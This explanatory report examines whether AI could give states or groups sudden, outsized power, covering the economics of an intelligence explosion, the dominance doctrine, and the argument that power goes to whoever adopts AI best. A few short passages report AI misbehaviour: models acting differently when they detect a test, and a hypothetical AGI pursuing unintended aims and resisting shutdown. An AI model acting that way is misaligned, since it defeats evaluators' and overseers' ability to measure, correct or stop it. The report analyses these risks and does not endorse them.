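# Whether AI Gives States and Non-State Actors Sudden, Disproportionate Gains in Power, and How Strategic Competition Changes the Risk

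## What a disproportionate gain in power means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise requires human thought, such as writing programs, reading scientific papers or planning supply routes. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies make them by running learning algorithms on huge amounts of text, images and code, which requires a lot of processing power, or compute. Because a hospital, a bank and an air force can all use the same model, governments treat AI as a source of both wealth and military strength, and many worry that a rival will get ahead.

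Earlier technologies give mixed guidance on how much to worry. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, gives the example of the marine chronometer, a clock for merchant shipping that let sailors work out their longitude. Countries that had been safe from European navies soon became vulnerable to them. Electricity mattered at least as much, but factories had to reorganise around it before it made them more productive. Both technologies changed what states could do, but they differed in how quickly the change came and in what people had to do to get it.

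### The shape of the gain

A non-linear gain is an increase in what an actor can do that is out of proportion to the extra money, compute, skilled people or time it put in. The table uses invented numbers to compare a proportional gain with three other shapes of gain.

| Input | Proportional | Diminishing | Compounding | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 4 | 0 |
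| 4 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.8 | 64 | 100 |

The diminishing result is the square root of the input, so each doubling of the input multiplies it by about 1.4. The compounding result is the square of the input, so each doubling multiplies it by four. Both are non-linear, but the argument about AI and power is mostly about the two right-hand columns, where an actor gets out far more than it put in.

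Compounding happens when part of the result goes back in as input. The usual example in AI is a model that does research to improve the next model, so progress speeds up. Analysts call the extreme version an intelligence explosion.

A threshold can produce a disproportionate gain without such feedback. Pruet and colleagues give an example from military planning. Suppose a supply route seems attractive for six decisions and turns out to be ruinous at the seventh. A planner who improves from looking three decisions ahead to looking six ahead still falls into the trap. A planner who looks seven ahead can avoid it, and can set such traps for anyone who looks less far. So although the planner improves gradually, the benefit comes all at once. Pruet and colleagues also describe an in-between case, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas such as computer security and ordinary elsewhere.

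Which column fits depends partly on what counts as the result. According to Pruet and colleagues, the largest models of early 2026 took more than ten billion times as much computing to build as the largest of 2010, and performance improved steadily over that period. If the result is a test score, steady improvement from so much more computing looks like diminishing returns. But it can look like a threshold if the result is whether a model can do a particular job unaided, because models fail for years and then succeed.

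### How much, compared with whom, and how fast

People who disagree about AI and power are often answering different questions. Some are asking how much a single actor gains, and others how much it gains relative to its rivals. Suppose one state can find 20 serious flaws a month in its rival's software, and the rival can find 10. If AI makes both ten times better, they find 200 and 100, and the ratio is still two to one. But both have gained a lot in absolute terms, and a third country without such AI is much worse off against either of them.

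Outcomes can change even when the ratio stays the same, because attack and defence may not benefit equally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term offence-defence balance for the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. A shift towards attack makes harm more likely or more damaging. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recounts a result by the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe that when both sides invest more in computer security, the extra spending tends to help the attacker at low levels of investment and the defender at high levels. Two sides can therefore grow at the same rate while one becomes safer or more exposed, and the defender gains the advantage only if it actually spends enough to reach those high levels.

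Being ahead may also give little advantage in some fields. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) considers fields near a performance ceiling, where the leader can barely outperform the followers. Safety then depends on whether the capability favours attack or defence. Even below a ceiling, a very good protein model might not make it easy to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model.

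The speed of a gain also matters. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, while the US Navy would still be bringing into service missile submarines it had designed expecting that rate. Those submarines deter nuclear attack because they are hard to find. If the same progress took a hundred years, navies would have time to design something else.

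A gain can be large, relative and sudden without lasting. The United States had the only atomic bombs in 1945, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

### From test score to power

Much of the evidence about AI comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for testing models. A benchmark score measures performance under test conditions and may reveal little about what a model can do outside them. *Converging Risks* (2026), a survey of AI and global security by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, gives two examples. Doing well on the entrance exam for American law schools does not show that a model can practise law, and scoring highly on virology questions does not show that it can help someone carry out harmful biological work. Models can also solve a hard problem once and then fail on a closely related one, and some behave differently when they detect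 a test. Benchmarks can also understate danger, since a model with a low score may still be dangerous once a determined user connects it to other software.

An actor gains the capability a model shows on a test only if it has access to the model and enough compute to run it. The model must also work reliably on the actor's own problems, which are messier than the test, and people must fit it into how they work. This is why the Federation of American Scientists argues that it is often right to study the human and the AI together, or the whole organisation.

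Power is a further step. It means the ability to get one's way when others resist, whether by wealth, force or influence. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from a Washington think tank, considers a state that has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Such a state would still have to apply AGI to valuable tasks, at a cost that beats the alternatives, and sometimes this might not work. CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

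- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the information that people around the world see
- new military capabilities
- large-scale loss of control over the AI
- political effects that follow from the rest

A state could lose power by some of these routes. Loss of control is the plainest case.

The conversion often stalls within organisations. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone sitting before a feast with their jaw wired shut. Black (2026) likewise argues in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* that AI's effect on the military balance will depend on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as technology.

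Power does not always rise in proportion to an AI model's test scores. For example, a model that finds flaws in software might be scored on whether it can break into a practice network. If an intelligence agency can use the model to enter a rival's real networks repeatedly without detection, the agency has a new capability. That capability becomes power if, as a result, the rival gives way in a dispute or cannot coordinate its forces in a war. A jump in scores may add almost no power if the rival repairs its systems in a week. Even when scores rise smoothly, a slight rise in reliability might produce a jump in power by letting the agency stop checking each step by hand and run a thousand operations at once.

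### Who might gain

The first group is the United States and its democratic allies, chiefly in Europe and East Asia. Its members are far from equal. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15 percent. These clusters are banks of specialised chips that train and run models. Draudt-Véjares and Lee (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, put the two countries' joint share of global computing power at over 90 percent, which leaves less than 10 percent for all other countries, including American allies. The production of notable models is less concentrated. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites South Korean government figures that the United States produced 59 in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight.

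The adversaries are China, Russia and other states such as Iran and North Korea. The word describes how Washington and its allies see these states and is not a claim about what each intends to do with AI. Among them, only China builds models close to the frontier. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Beijing sees AI as a way to modernise its economy and depend less on foreign technology. Russia matters more as a user of AI, because the war in Ukraine has pushed it to develop autonomous weapons quickly.

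Semi-aligned states, such as India, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the Gulf monarchies, work with the western democracies on some matters and with their adversaries on others. Kazakhstan has signed Pax Silica, a US-led agreement on AI supply chains, and has also joined China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. "Semi-aligned" is best read as a description of what a state does on a given issue, since a state can buy its chips from one side and its gas from the other, and formal allies bargain too. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) uses a rival term, "technological swing states", for middle powers with both technical ability and room to manoeuvre. Its three cases are India, Singapore and South Korea, which is a treaty ally of the United States. Draudt-Véjares and Lee see South Korea's alignment with Washington as a way to build leverage of its own.

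Non-state actors include criminal gangs, terrorist networks and lone individuals. They have little money or compute, so they depend on what they can rent, steal or download. Open-weight models matter to them because anyone can download, run and modify these models. *AI could empower non-state actors and overwhelm security organizations* (2025), by the Canadian government foresight body Policy Horizons Canada, warns that such actors may gain capabilities that only states used to have, and may adopt them faster than states do. Non-state actors are often hard to distinguish from governments, since states also act through hackers and contractors whom they can disown.

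AI companies are also non-state actors, but they are very different from criminal gangs. They build the frontier models and understand them better than any government does. Segal compares roughly $3.3 billion of US federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. These companies sell across borders and are subject to the laws of the country they are in, and their relations with governments can break down. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk while the US military was using its model, Claude, in operations in Iran.

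### Five problems and three positions

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, listed five problems that AGI could pose for national security. Mitre presented them to a US Senate subcommittee the following month in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025).

The first is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon". Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses that its owner could launch a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate in kind. This is a threshold gain with a first-mover advantage, an extra benefit from reaching the threshold before others.

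AGI might also shift the broader balance of power as militaries adopt it at scale. It could change whether it is easier to hide forces or to find them, whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones, and whether commanders should centralise decisions. Mitre notes that in past military innovation, the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than being first to invent it.

The third problem is that AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that takes non-experts through the steps of making a dangerous weapon, including one capable of mass casualties. As Mitre says, knowing how to build such a weapon is not the same as building it, but other advances are making the practical work easier. The relevant measure is uplift, or how much AI raises an actor's chance of completing a harmful task above what it would be with the tools the actor already had.

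An AGI might act on its own, pursuing aims that its makers did not intend and resisting attempts to turn it off. In that case, no state or group would hold the power the AGI gained.

The last problem is instability during the race. Governments act on what they believe a rival is about to achieve, so a mistaken belief that a rival will soon have a decisive weapon could start an arms build-up or a war as easily as a correct one.

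Analysts hold three main views of these dangers. Some think the first state to build very advanced AI could win a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. Others see AI as a powerful but normal technology whose benefits will arrive gradually and go to whoever adopts it best. The third view, which the political scientist James Fearon takes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), is that nuclear weapons will continue to limit what states can do to one another while small groups gain dangerous new abilities.

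They part on a handful of questions of fact:

- Does a lead in AI compound, or do rivals copy it within months?
- Do better models win wars, or do training, factories and organisation still decide them?
- Could AI ever let a state attack a nuclear power without suffering retaliation?
- How much does a model add to what a small group could already do?

Timing runs through all of them, since even a very large lead is worth much less if rivals have time to respond.

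## The case that the first state to build very advanced AI could dominate

Some analysts think the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work, could soon win a decisive strategic advantage because rivals would not have time to respond. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Chapter 5 suggests that a lead of a few months might be enough. The leader could then establish a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker whom no one can challenge. The size of the lead needed depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

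*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine and collects statements from people who hold it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, for instance, compare the only nation with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They think such a nation could reshape world affairs on its own terms, and that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable.

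The argument has four steps. AI first takes over AI research and rapidly improves itself. The improved AI then speeds up the rest of science, then industry, and finally the production of weapons that older forces cannot match. If each step has a 70 percent chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance of all four is only 24 percent. An early superintelligence might also bypass the later steps by disabling a rival's forces through hacking, which would require no new factories.

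### AI takes over AI research

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that AI could do the work of AI researchers. They read papers, think of experiments, write code, run it and interpret the results, all on computers, so an AI could do the job without robots or a laboratory. Aschenbrenner estimated that by 2027 there would be enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading company in 2024.

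Aschenbrenner expects AI researchers to add roughly a million times more research effort but to make progress only about ten times faster. Human researchers were already making AI software about three times more efficient each year, which comes to 100,000-fold in a decade. At ten times that pace, AI researchers would make the same gain in a year.

This assumes almost complete automation. If AI did 70 percent of the work instantly and people did the other 30 percent at their old pace, research could go at most 3.3 times faster. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to do at least 90 percent of the work. Aschenbrenner accepts that the last part may be hard to automate, but expects a delay of only a couple of years. In one version of the forecast, research goes 1.5 to 2 times faster in 2026–27, at least three times faster in 2027–28 and ten times faster in 2028–29. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*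 (Ord, 2026) describes the automation so far as partial, with AI helping to write code and run experiments.

Adding automated researchers also does not add chips, and AI research depends on experiments that use a lot of compute. Aschenbrenner thinks this is the most important bottleneck, and credits his friend James Bradbury with the best version of the objection. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, but a much smaller number of people at AI companies make most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury attributes this to the academics' lack of compute. If he is right, adding millions of automated researchers might not help much either.

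Aschenbrenner replies that most academics were not working on large language models and did not know the companies' methods. Automated researchers could also use compute better, by testing ideas on small models and checking code thoroughly before running it. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and pointless experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. This makes a tenfold speed-up plausible, but it is an informal estimate based on what people could save, and automated researchers might achieve more or less.

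### When progress feeds on itself

A tenfold speed-up in AI research could still fade. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. An intelligence explosion can happen only if better AI adds research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder.

Economists express this with a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers. Progress then speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency would take if the first took a year and adding researchers never made each one less productive.

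| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

Ord gives the standard equation behind such models. Software efficiency, A, grows at a rate of δ × L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With AI researchers, L equals the stock of chips, C, multiplied by A. Growth is then proportional to A^(1+λ−β), so progress accelerates when λ is larger than β. Since r is λ divided by β, this means r is above 1.

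Aschenbrenner's figures allow a rough estimate of r. Over four years, software became about 100 times more efficient, while the research staff at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold, and certainly less than a hundredfold. A hundredfold gain in efficiency is 6.6 doublings and a tenfold increase in staff is 3.3, so r is about 2. If staff had grown nearly a hundredfold, r would be just above 1. Aschenbrenner also reports that Tom Davidson and Carl Shulman, and separately the research group Epoch AI, found returns high enough for explosive growth.

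But this estimate attributes all the progress to the increase in people, even though they were also getting more chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that compute for notable frontier training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, or roughly 400-fold over four years. If extra hardware for experiments accounted for tenfold of the hundredfold gain, then ten times as many people produced only the other tenfold, and r falls from 2 to 1, exactly the borderline. Aschenbrenner would answer that more efficient software also makes experiments require less compute, so AI researchers could run more of them on the same chips. That supports his case but does not show whether r is above or below 1.

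Sceptics doubt that AI progress would accelerate into an intelligence explosion. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists the philosopher David Thorstad among critics who think the arguments for an explosion rest on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth, or about what extra intelligence would achieve in practice. It also cites critics who point to diminishing returns, physical limits and the difficulty of evaluating improvements. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) attributes a similar objection to the AI researcher François Chollet.

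The equation already includes diminishing returns, so the question is whether they are steep enough to bring r below 1. Even if they are, a sudden millionfold increase in research effort could produce a large one-off gain before progress slowed, which is Aschenbrenner's fallback argument. That gain might be all a state needs if it aims to be far ahead of a rival for a year or two.

### How fast the loop can turn

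If r is 2, the doublings in the table keep getting shorter, and infinitely many of them fit into about 41 months, which doesn't happen in any real process. Ord explains that the model goes wrong by treating improvement as continuous, when AI improves in steps. Someone must design a better system, train it and put it to work before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

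If the generation time is fixed, only so many cycles fit into a year, so progress can be faster than exponential but cannot become infinite at a particular date. Infinite progress would require the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough, which Ord thinks is very unlikely. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but such quick cycles cover too little of the work to go far on their own. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the machines that make advanced chips can take decades.

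Ord therefore thinks an explosion might go through several phases. AI would progress at the pace of human research, then speed up as automation shortened the cycle. Once the cycle could not get much shorter, progress would continue at a fast but steady exponential rate until it leveled off. It might level off well below the limits of intelligence, for example because neural networks or silicon chips had reached their own limits.

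This weakens the most dramatic version of the argument, but a state does not need infinite growth to dominate. Ord points out that a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human-only progress into each year. He also expects faster AI research to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

The equation mostly describes how many AI workers a given stock of chips can run, rather than how intelligent they are. Ord notes that even unlimited compute might not make current systems good at work where no one has a clear way to score the answers. Much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers, which many problems in diplomacy and strategy lack.

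Governments may not be able to tell from the data which path they are on. Ord shows that high returns over a limited period cannot prove that an explosion is under way, and low returns cannot rule one out. Measurements of AI ability are noisy, and near the borderline a small error in r completely changes the forecast.

### What a few months would be worth

The value of a lead depends on how fast the leaders are moving. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this to a cycling race. When riders reach a downhill stretch, the distance between them grows even if the time gap stays the same.

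Suppose one state is six months ahead and its rival follows the same path. If capability doubles every year, six months is half a doubling, so the leader has a 1.4-fold edge. If it doubles every two months, six months is three doublings and the edge is eightfold. If software improved 100,000-fold in a year, as in Aschenbrenner's scenario, the same lead would give an edge of about 300-fold.

Aschenbrenner's *The free world must prevail* claims that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead of "mere months could be decisive", because a few months could separate AI of roughly human ability from AI far above it. The leading state could perhaps use this first superintelligence to shut down a rival's forces by hacking, or to direct a limited number of drones against the rival's leaders. Elsewhere, Aschenbrenner speaks of leads of one to three years.

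How much power a state gains from more efficient AI software depends on how many chips it and its rivals have. A state with an eightfold lead in efficiency can run eight times as many AI workers on the same chips, but a rival with eight times the chips could run just as many. In May 2025 the United States had about five times China's share of AI computing, so an eightfold software lead would have put China only about 1.6 times ahead in AI labour. The same lead would have put the United States about 40 times ahead.

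The calculation also assumes that the rival stays six months behind. Aschenbrenner considers this unsafe to assume, because China could steal the main algorithms or a finished model and start its own explosion. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, notes that the strong version of the argument makes a related assumption that beyond some point the leader can keep or extend its lead indefinitely. He thinks such a point is plausible. The feedback argument gives a reason to think the gap might widen for a while, but not that it would last after progress levels off.

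### From AI research to the rest of science

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. The amount of cognitive work that AI can do is growing more than twentyfold a year, according to Forethought's newsletter on the paper. Even if AI improved at half that rate, its contribution to technology could overtake that of all human researchers and then keep growing.

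"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates what faster technological progress would mean for governments by compressing the last hundred years into ten. The Manhattan Project would begin in October 1926, and the first bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. People would not think or negotiate any faster, so they would have far less time to avoid mistakes.

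AI has sometimes jumped decades ahead of an earlier trend. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) examines how accurately researchers could predict the shapes of the most complex proteins. Accuracy rose from about 14 percent in 1994 to about 32 percent in 2016. At that pace, the field would have reached the accuracy of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, in the 2070s.

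They also describe how AI could make difficult research faster and cheaper. A small team of mathematicians might spend a year and about a million dollars to produce one promising idea for breaking a code. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars, so the search would be worth doing even if nearly all of the ideas were useless.

But this works only when checking an answer takes little time and equipment. Code-breaking and some weapon designs may meet this condition. A new drug still has to go through trials, and particle physics needs enormous machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such fields would speed up less. So the evidence supports very fast progress in some areas of science, but the claim about a century of technology assumes that slow experiments will not hold up the rest. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they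 knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though a state that had made one would try to keep it secret.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

The industrial part of the argument starts with robots. Aschenbrenner thinks the main obstacle to good robots is a software problem that AI researchers could solve. Robots could then build factories that make more robots. Economic output would buy more labour, which would produce more output.

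The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries began to grow much faster than the rest of the world.

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), asks whether a country with a lead in AI could dominate others without attacking them. Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson considers a world in which a country's growth rate rises with its output. For example, an economy of 60 units might grow by 6 percent a year while one of 40 units grows by 4 percent. The larger economy would keep growing relative to the smaller one, and the gap between their growth rates would widen.

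Trade changes the result because the United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If the countries producing the other 75 percent traded freely with one another, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest of the world. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, and an AI lead might raise the United States above that threshold alone. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of American to foreign output rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73 percent.

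A simpler calculation shows how long this might take if the leader grew much faster from the beginning. Suppose a country has 25 percent of world output and grows 30 percent a year, the threshold for "explosive" growth in Davidson (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, while the rest of the world grows 3 percent. The country starts with one-third as much output as the rest of the world and needs nine times as much to reach a 90 percent share, so the ratio must rise 27-fold. It grows by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.262, each year, so this takes about 14 years. The country passes half of world output in less than five years.

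The result depends heavily on how fast everyone else grows. If they grew 15 percent a year by copying the leader's technology, the leader would take about 27 years to reach 90 percent. If their growth caught up to the leader's 30 percent, the leader would never reach 90 percent.

Forethought's analysis treats copying as the most serious objection. Followers can adopt inventions without repeating the research, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also want foreign customers. An AI built in the United States might direct workers in German factories to make better robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales by American companies. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined effort to stop its technology from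 spreading. This seems most likely to happen through an alliance that extended today's controls on chip exports.

Members of an alliance with 51 percent of world output might prefer not to leave the other 49 percent behind, because members with 26 percent could later follow that precedent and do the same to their partners. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could overcome this fear.

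The Industrial Revolution is another reason to doubt that one state could dominate. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, acknowledges that it concentrated power in a few countries, but that there were always several and they kept one another in check. A common objection is that no single project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answers with a simple model in which the leader keeps its discoveries secret, so its lead widens. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* adds that spying and leaks happen at human speed, so stolen secrets might be out of date by the time a rival could use them.

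A country that pulled ahead could lose its lead once it reached the limits of technology and others caught up. Davidson suggests in a post for Forethought that it might make the lead permanent by taking resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. It is unclear whether other countries would let it take more than its share.

The post also considers whether a company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would need to control more than half of the world's productive physical capital, which totals about $400 trillion. Starting with $1 trillion and doubling every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months. Davidson thought a doubling time of about a year was more likely just after AGI. At that rate, the same growth would take nine years, giving governments and competitors plenty of time to react. Davidson later became more open to faster doubling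 if a software explosion came first.

The industrial link is the most speculative so far. Davidson reasons carefully about what would follow from accelerating growth, but he assumes that growth will accelerate, and the post acknowledges that most economists do not share this assumption. The post also leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

### From factories to military dominance

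Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in. The US-led coalition had better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft, and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

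If technology advances ten times faster, a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 years at the old rate. But a lead of six months equals only five years, much less than the gap in the Gulf War. The Gulf War therefore supports the claim about a lead of years better than the claim about a lead of months. For a lead of months to be decisive, the first superintelligence would itself have to defeat an enemy before new weapons were ready.

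The coalition in 1991 also had its weapons in service and crews trained to use them. A superintelligent designer would still need factories, materials and tests. Generous and colleagues note that the US Navy's first Columbia-class submarine, which shipbuilders started in 2020, is due for completion in 2031, and that even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. They warn that defenders may be too slow to adapt, but such delays would equally hinder a leading state trying to turn a discovery into military power. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the factories too. The military step of the argument therefore depends on the industrial step.

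Aschenbrenner extends the claim to opponents with nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not have. Better sensors might find submarines and missile launchers, and swarms of small drones might disable them. This argument relies on technologies that could exist, and Aschenbrenner does not explain how a leader could be confident that all of them would work on the first attempt.

The comparison with the conquistadors, which Aschenbrenner also uses, has a similar weakness, because superior technology helped the Spaniards but did not win the war alone. About 500 Spaniards under Hernán Cortés helped bring down an empire of several million people, but they had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population.

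Even if every step in the argument held, the first state would gain power only if it controlled what it had built. According to Amadori and colleagues, the belief that a state could keep control separates the dominance doctrine from the view that superintelligence would escape human control. They also question whether a state that won the race would remain stable at home. If its army and police consisted of machines that obeyed whoever held the passwords, a small group could take over the state.

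## The case that gains come gradually, to those who adopt AI best

The argument for dominance focuses on who builds the most capable AI first. Other analysts think invention matters less than diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy or a military. They expect states to gain power from AI over decades, as companies, ministries and armies learn to work with it. They also think a country could gain the most from a technology it did not invent.

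The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this view its best-known name, "AI as normal technology", in an April 2025 essay, and restated it that September in their newsletter of the same name. They expect AI's effects to come slowly even if models keep improving quickly, because AI does good or harm only when people use it. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which changed society a great deal.

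### Inventing a technology and profiting from it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) asks why some states were better than others at adopting new technologies on a large scale. According to *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review by Wellisz (2024) for the International Monetary Fund, his answer is that countries rise more by using a broad technology in many industries than by dominating a few leading ones. Ding disagrees with the common explanation that a great power rises by inventing something, dominating the new industry and collecting large profits until others catch up.

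Many industries can use a general-purpose technology, but each has to adapt it. Early versions are crude and expensive, so the inventor's head start brings little advantage. The larger gains come later, when ordinary firms fit the technology to their own work. To do this, they need many competent engineers and common standards that let one firm use another's parts and methods. Ding calls the education, training and standards behind this "skill infrastructure". A country with more of it adopts the technology in more industries, grows faster for decades and can afford stronger armed forces.

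A technology that modestly improves much of the economy can add more to total output than one that transforms a small industry. Tripling the output of an industry that makes up 2 percent of the economy raises total output by 4 percent, while making half of the economy 20 percent more productive raises it by 10 percent.

One of Ding's cases is the period from 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain. Germany was the stronger challenger in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time. The British chemist William Perkin discovered the first commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856, but by 1913 German companies made more than 80 percent of the world's dyes. The United States was strong in machine tools, which cut metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. This method of production began in gun-making and spread to sewing machines, bicycles and cars.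 In 1862 Congress had given the states land to fund colleges of engineering and farming, which helped train large numbers of mechanical engineers. Few graduates were leading scientists, but they could make the machines work in ordinary factories.

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that American output per person rose from 77 percent of Britain's in 1870 to 108 percent in 1913, while Germany's rose from 58 percent to 74 percent. American output per person needed to grow only about 0.8 percentage points a year faster than Britain's, a difference that few people would have noticed in any one year.

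The case does not prove that adoption was the cause, because the United States also had a huge internal market and plenty of coal, ore and land. Output per person is also a poor guide to how a war will go. Germany had relied on Chilean saltpetre to make explosives, and the British navy cut off the supply in 1914. Germany replaced it using the Haber-Bosch process, a German invention that Pruet and colleagues mention. Without its chemical industry, Germany might have run short of ammunition early in the war. So a lead in one narrow field can matter a great deal to a state's power even if it adds little to economic growth.

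Analysts who accept Ding's reasoning still disagree about who is ahead in AI. Ding judged in 2024 that the United States was better placed than China to spread AI skills across its economy. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI at scale, such as in factories, ports and hospitals. The answer depends partly on whether one compares the share of people who use AI or the total number of users. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese. Because China has more people, that still comes to 2.6 Chinese users for every American user.

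### What a military has to change

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked at the Pentagon, makes a similar argument about armed forces, which he calls adoption-capacity theory. How fast a military innovation spreads, and whom it helps, depends on how much money it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Expensive innovations that fit existing routines help rich, established powers, while disruptive ones can help newcomers because their officers have less to lose.

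The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. Its admirals had made their careers on the best battleships in the world, so they valued carriers mainly for launching planes to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships. They came to treat the carrier as a floating airfield that could attack on its own, and in December 1941 planes from six Japanese carriers attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor.

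Navies found aircraft carriers hard to copy even after everyone understood what they were for. A crew must run the ship, launch and land planes, and coordinate with the rest of the fleet at the same time. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that China had been working on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent.

Horowitz expects militaries to adopt AI easily where it speeds up a job they already do. Project Maven, an American programme that uses AI to search drone video, threatened nobody's status. Swarms of cheap drones could meet more resistance, because they could replace crewed aircraft and so threaten the pilots who run air forces. Horowitz blames this kind of resistance for the US military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself.

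Adoption-capacity theory does not rule out a large first-mover advantage. The leader's advantage will be short if military AI stays close to commercial AI, because rivals can buy or copy it, but it will last longer if military AI depends on secret military research or on more compute than most countries can afford. Horowitz limited the analysis to narrow AI, which does one task such as recognising images. The history of aircraft carriers may be a poor guide to an AI that can plan operations, write its own software and teach soldiers how to use it.

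### Why adoption takes time

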